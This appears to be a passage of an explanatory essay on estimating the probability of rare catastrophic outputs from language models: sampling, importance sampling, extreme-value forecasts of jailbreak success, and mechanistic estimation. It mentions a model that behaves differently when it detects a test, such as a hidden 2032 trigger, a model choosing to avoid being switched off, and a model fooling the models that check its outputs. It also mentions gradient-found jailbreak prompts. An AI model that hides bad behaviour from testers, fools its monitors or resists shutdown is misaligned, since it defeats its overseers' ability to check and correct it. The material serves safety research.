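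*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports the closest measurements. Wu and Hilton fed random text to three small models with one, two and four layers. They drew every token independently from a fixed list, which produced strings of hexadecimal characters, jumbled Python code or English words in no sensible order. For each of eight kinds of text, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model and counted how often each token got the highest score. Many tokens came first less than once in 100,000 inputs, and some only about once in a billion. So even these small models produce a wide range of outputs from gibberish, some of them extremely rarely.

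These models are far smaller than any chatbot, and the experiment covered only the next token. With larger models, gibberish matters mainly because attackers can use it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. One algorithm for finding jailbreaks, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, replaces tokens one at a time, using gradients to choose promising replacements. The resulting text often looks like nonsense, and no ordinary user would type it by chance.

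### The probability of a catastrophe

Developers can't write down the right answer to every prompt, but they may be able to state which outputs must never occur. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* turns this into a mathematical problem with three ingredients:

- an input distribution D, which gives the probability of each prompt x
- a model M, which produces an output M(x)
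- a catastrophe detector C, which returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not

The problem is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from D. The Center, a non-profit research group, gives the example of an engineering assistant that suggests actions for a project. In that example, a catastrophe would be a suggestion that causes large-scale harm, such as a plan for a doomsday device.

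The distribution need not describe ordinary use. Companies employ red teams to look for prompts that make a model misbehave, and a red team's way of producing prompts also defines a distribution. Even if the team has never succeeded, it might still have a small chance of success.

Random sampling works when the probability of a catastrophe is well above one divided by the number of samples. When the probability is far below that, the tester almost always sees no catastrophes. With 65,536 prompts and a true probability of one in a billion, the chance of seeing at least one catastrophe is about 1 in 15,000. The tester would almost certainly get the same result if the probability were 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. By the rule of three, it takes about 3 billion tests with no catastrophes to show at 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below one in a billion.

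The difference between such tiny probabilities matters because people use these models so much. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure with a probability of one in a billion occurs about once a day. A failure with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would occur about once in 270 million years.

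### Searching for rare outputs

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by sampling from a distribution that makes the event more common, then correcting for the change. The tester draws prompts from a new distribution q instead of the original p, and gives each catastrophic prompt the weight p(x)/q(x). Suppose catastrophic prompts make up a tenth of q, and each is 100 million times as likely under q as under p. The probability of a catastrophic prompt under p is then 0.1 × 10⁻⁸, or one in a billion, and a thousand samples from q are enough to estimate it closely.

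The difficulty is finding a suitable q. Wu and Hilton treated the appearance of one chosen token as a stand-in for a catastrophe, and tried two ways of making it more common. The first raises the probability of each input token according to its average effect on the chosen token's score. The second takes a random walk through possible prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The first method did better on smaller models and the random walk did better on larger ones.

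Both methods fail if nobody can find a prompt that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any text into 256 seemingly random bits. Finding a text that produces a given result is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that result as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the bits as fair coin tosses.

They therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the values inside the network and estimates how often those values would produce the rare output. Their best version splits the values in the last layer into two parts, a and b, that are uncorrelated across the samples, then combines every a with every b. With 65,536 samples, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and sorting avoids the need to check them one by one. The method assumes that the parts are independent,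 but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 is uncorrelated with its own square.

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, allowing each about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the method that recombines the two parts. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every token.

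That ranking depended on a correction that nobody could make in practice, because it used a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Wu and Hilton applied it to each method's estimates because importance sampling often returned exactly zero, which the scoring rule could not handle. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the correction. Importance sampling frequently gave zero for the rarest tokens, and recombining the parts gave estimates that were too high, especially for those tokens.

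Parulekar and Liu added a method that reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with artificial values for the last layer, keeps those that come closest to producing the chosen token, replaces the rest with slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. If each stage keeps half the values, an event that takes 30 stages has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. The method's estimates were less biased but more scattered, and some were far too low because the starting distribution did not match the model's real values.

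Which method comes out best depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gives an estimate q of a true probability p a penalty of

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu found that the recombining method beat theirs under this rule because its estimates tended to be too high. When they penalised both directions about equally, their method did better on two of the three models and tied on the third. Someone deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer the estimates that are too high.

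All these tests concern a single token, which a developer could easily block. Real catastrophes would involve long outputs or a series of actions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) considers whole answers. Chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. The paper therefore estimates the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt, by sampling from a deliberately less safe model and reweighting the results. Small changes to a prompt can alter that probability considerably.

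### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Because a model's answers to the same prompt vary randomly, Jones and colleagues also measured the probability that each prompt would produce a certain harmful output. A prompt that has never caused harm in testing may still have a one-in-a-million probability of doing so, and some prompts will have much higher probabilities than others. They then forecast the highest probability in a larger collection of prompts.

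Their forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. For many distributions, when n is large,

−ln Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

where c and k are positive constants. The researchers fitted them to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set and extended the curve to larger n. Suppose −ln Q is 20 at 100 prompts and 10 at 1,000. It then halves with each tenfold increase:

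| Number of prompts | Estimated probability for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0000002% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 29% |

A developer who tested only 1,000 of these prompts would probably see no harm, but a million prompts would include some that often cause harm.

A harmful answer can also become likely over many prompts, even if no single prompt is especially risky. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

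To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used small samples of the requests to forecast how likely the most effective request in a larger sample was to produce a specific harmful answer. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes and models, 72 per cent were. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

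They also asked whether a model given different instructions would choose a harmful option, such as avoiding being switched off, in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. A model's answers to such questions may not match how it behaves when it can act freely.

None of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered more than a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use would be a millionfold increase. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. In practice, attackers change prompts that fail, and users find new uses for a model, so the curve fitted to the old prompts may no longer apply.

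### Calculating instead of sampling

The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of rare failures from the structure of the network. Its 2025 progress report, *Competing with sampling*, gives a simple example. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each has a one-in-a-million probability, and analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing one catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

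The Center's researchers conjecture that something similar is possible for every network. Their "matching sampling principle" is that every network has a short explanation of its structure that lets a method estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does, in comparable computing time. The explanation can be as long as the network itself, and people need not be able to understand it.

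The method must also be "mechanistic", a term the Center has not defined precisely. Suppose someone checks 100 of a network's 2ⁿ possible inputs and the output is 1 each time. A sampler would estimate the average output as 1, assuming that the other inputs are similar. A mechanistic method whose only other information suggested an average of 0 would return 100/2ⁿ, because it would count the checked inputs but infer nothing from them about the rest without a structural reason.

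The strongest result so far is for networks with random weights. Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They started from the known distribution of the inputs and worked out the means and correlations of the units' values layer by layer, correcting for departures from a bell curve. For the same amount of computation, in networks with 256 units per layer, the squared error of their best versions was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

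The new method's advantage was especially clear for rare events. Sampling with 5,695 inputs is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,695. With the same computing power, the new method's typical error was under 30 per cent for probabilities down to about 1 in 570,000, and it remained better than all the alternatives down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

The calculation doesn't yet work for trained networks. Training gives the weights a structure that the calculation does not allow for, and a chatbot's inputs follow no known formula. The Center's 2025 report describes partial progress on networks in which only the last of two layers is trained, but the calculation is much further from working for language models.

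### Models that notice a test

Every method that uses test prompts has trouble if a model can tell those prompts from real ones. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that checks each prompt for signs that the year is 2032. The model behaves exactly as its developer wants if it finds none, but does something completely different if it finds enough.

Testers could change the dates in a set of news articles to 2032, but the altered articles might contain inconsistencies that the model could use to distinguish them from real ones. The tests would then cover only prompts that trigger good behaviour. Even a billion tests without a failure would not show what the model would do in 2032.

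Language models sometimes produce remarks that they suspect a test, but such a remark doesn't show that the suspicion changes the model's behavior. Testers also have to compare the rate of these remarks in tests with the rate in ordinary use, because a suspicion that is present everywhere can't help a model tell tests from real requests.

Hilton suggests making the test prompts more varied instead of writing one convincing fake article. A tester who doesn't know who will be president in 2032 could fill in the name and other unknown details at random. Very few of the articles would be convincing, but some might be. If one unit in the network checks the president's name and two others check other details, a mechanistic method could find that all three together trigger the bad behaviour, and estimate how often they would do so, without anyone writing a convincing article.

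The estimate does not need to be precise. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a well-behaved model to take by accident, so a model that takes them deliberately when it sees an opportunity should have a much higher probability of catastrophe than a well-behaved one. But a rough estimate can distinguish the two only if the tester's distribution includes some prompts that the dangerous model would mistake for a real opportunity.

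### Arguments that certainty is impossible

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that tests can never show that a language model has learned the right goals. In his example, a model might have learned to tell people the truth, or to tell the truth only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. All the evidence from before that date fits both rules. The date has now passed, but a later one would work just as well. Arvan concludes that people will have to keep AI systems in check the way they keep one another in check, through policing, military force and social incentives.

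This is right about observed behaviour, and it applies to anything that people test. A bridge that has held for 50 years is also consistent with a law of nature that makes it collapse tomorrow. Engineers reject that law because of what they know about steel, since no past test could rule it out. The fact that endless alternative rules exist also doesn't show that any of them is likely. Training would have to produce a network that computes the date or detects that it has gained power, and its weights would have to contain that computation.

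Arvan replies that research on the inside of networks has the same weakness, because it relies on a tiny sample of situations. Much current work does, since it observes a network's internal values on chosen inputs. But a proof from the weights can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Such proofs exist for some small networks, but nobody can yet produce one for the goals of a large language model.

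Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that mathematical checks have limits of their own. The paper considers three properties that a procedure for certifying AI systems might have:

- It is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system.
- It is complete if it certifies every aligned system, with a guarantee that covers all inputs.
- It is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

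Agarwal claims that a procedure can have any two of these properties but never all three.

Part of the argument comes from the theory of computation. Checking whether a ReLU network has a given property is NP-hard, so no efficient method can settle every case unless P equals NP, which few experts expect. For systems that can simulate any computer program, no method can settle every case even with unlimited time. Agarwal notes that today's language models can't do this, because they accept prompts of limited length and calculate with limited precision.

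Agarwal illustrates the limits of finite evidence with a system that receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answers except when x is between those two values. If no test falls there, a tester can't tell the aligned system from the misaligned one, so a sound procedure must reject both.

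That is correct for a tester who sees only the system's answers, but a procedure that can read the parameter θ can decide immediately, and is sound, complete and tractable for this whole family of systems. Agarwal's proof assumes that the procedure can only try inputs, although the paper's definition gives it the system itself. The argument about finite evidence therefore applies to testing but not to proof. The hardness result does apply to proofs, but only to methods that must work for every network.

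Agarwal also trained a network with 2 inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A simple form of bound propagation proved this for up to 49 per cent of the square and was inconclusive for larger parts. But the network was only 95 per cent accurate at the points Agarwal checked, so its output may fall below 0.5 in some places. An exact check would be easy, because 32 units can divide the square into at most 529 parts, each with its own linear formula.

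A developer also doesn't need completeness. If a sound procedure rejects a thousand good systems but certifies one useful system, the developer can use that one. In practice, no one has such a procedure for a capable language model.

### Narrower guarantees

One response to these arguments is to guarantee a model's behaviour only within a stated domain. Agarwal accepts that a procedure can then be both sound and tractable. This suits a model that turns spoken commands into one of 20 instructions for a machine, since engineers can list the instructions and restrict the commands. The guarantee does not cover any input outside the domain. For a public chatbot, a domain narrow enough to describe exactly would exclude most of what people ask, and a domain such as "ordinary English requests" has no formula that a proof could use.

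Another response is to guarantee only that the model is harmless, so that its behaviour is always acceptable even if it isn't always correct. The catastrophe detector is an example of this approach. Nearly all of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts then need no right answer, because any harmless reply to gibberish is acceptable. But the guarantee doesn't cover whether the model is truthful or useful. If the detector checked only for large-scale harm, a model that lied to its users about small matters would pass.

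The Alignment Research Center says it does not know how to build a detector that reliably catches catastrophes and still lets a useful model pass. One idea is to have a group of language models investigate each output, but a more capable model might learn to fool them. Even with a perfect detector, verification would still be hard, because showing that a model never triggers it means proving a claim about every possible prompt, and the same hardness result applies.

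A limit outside the model, like the one on the delivery robot's speed, avoids that problem. A model with no access to a company's bank account cannot empty it on its own, whatever the prompt, although it might persuade an employee to do so.
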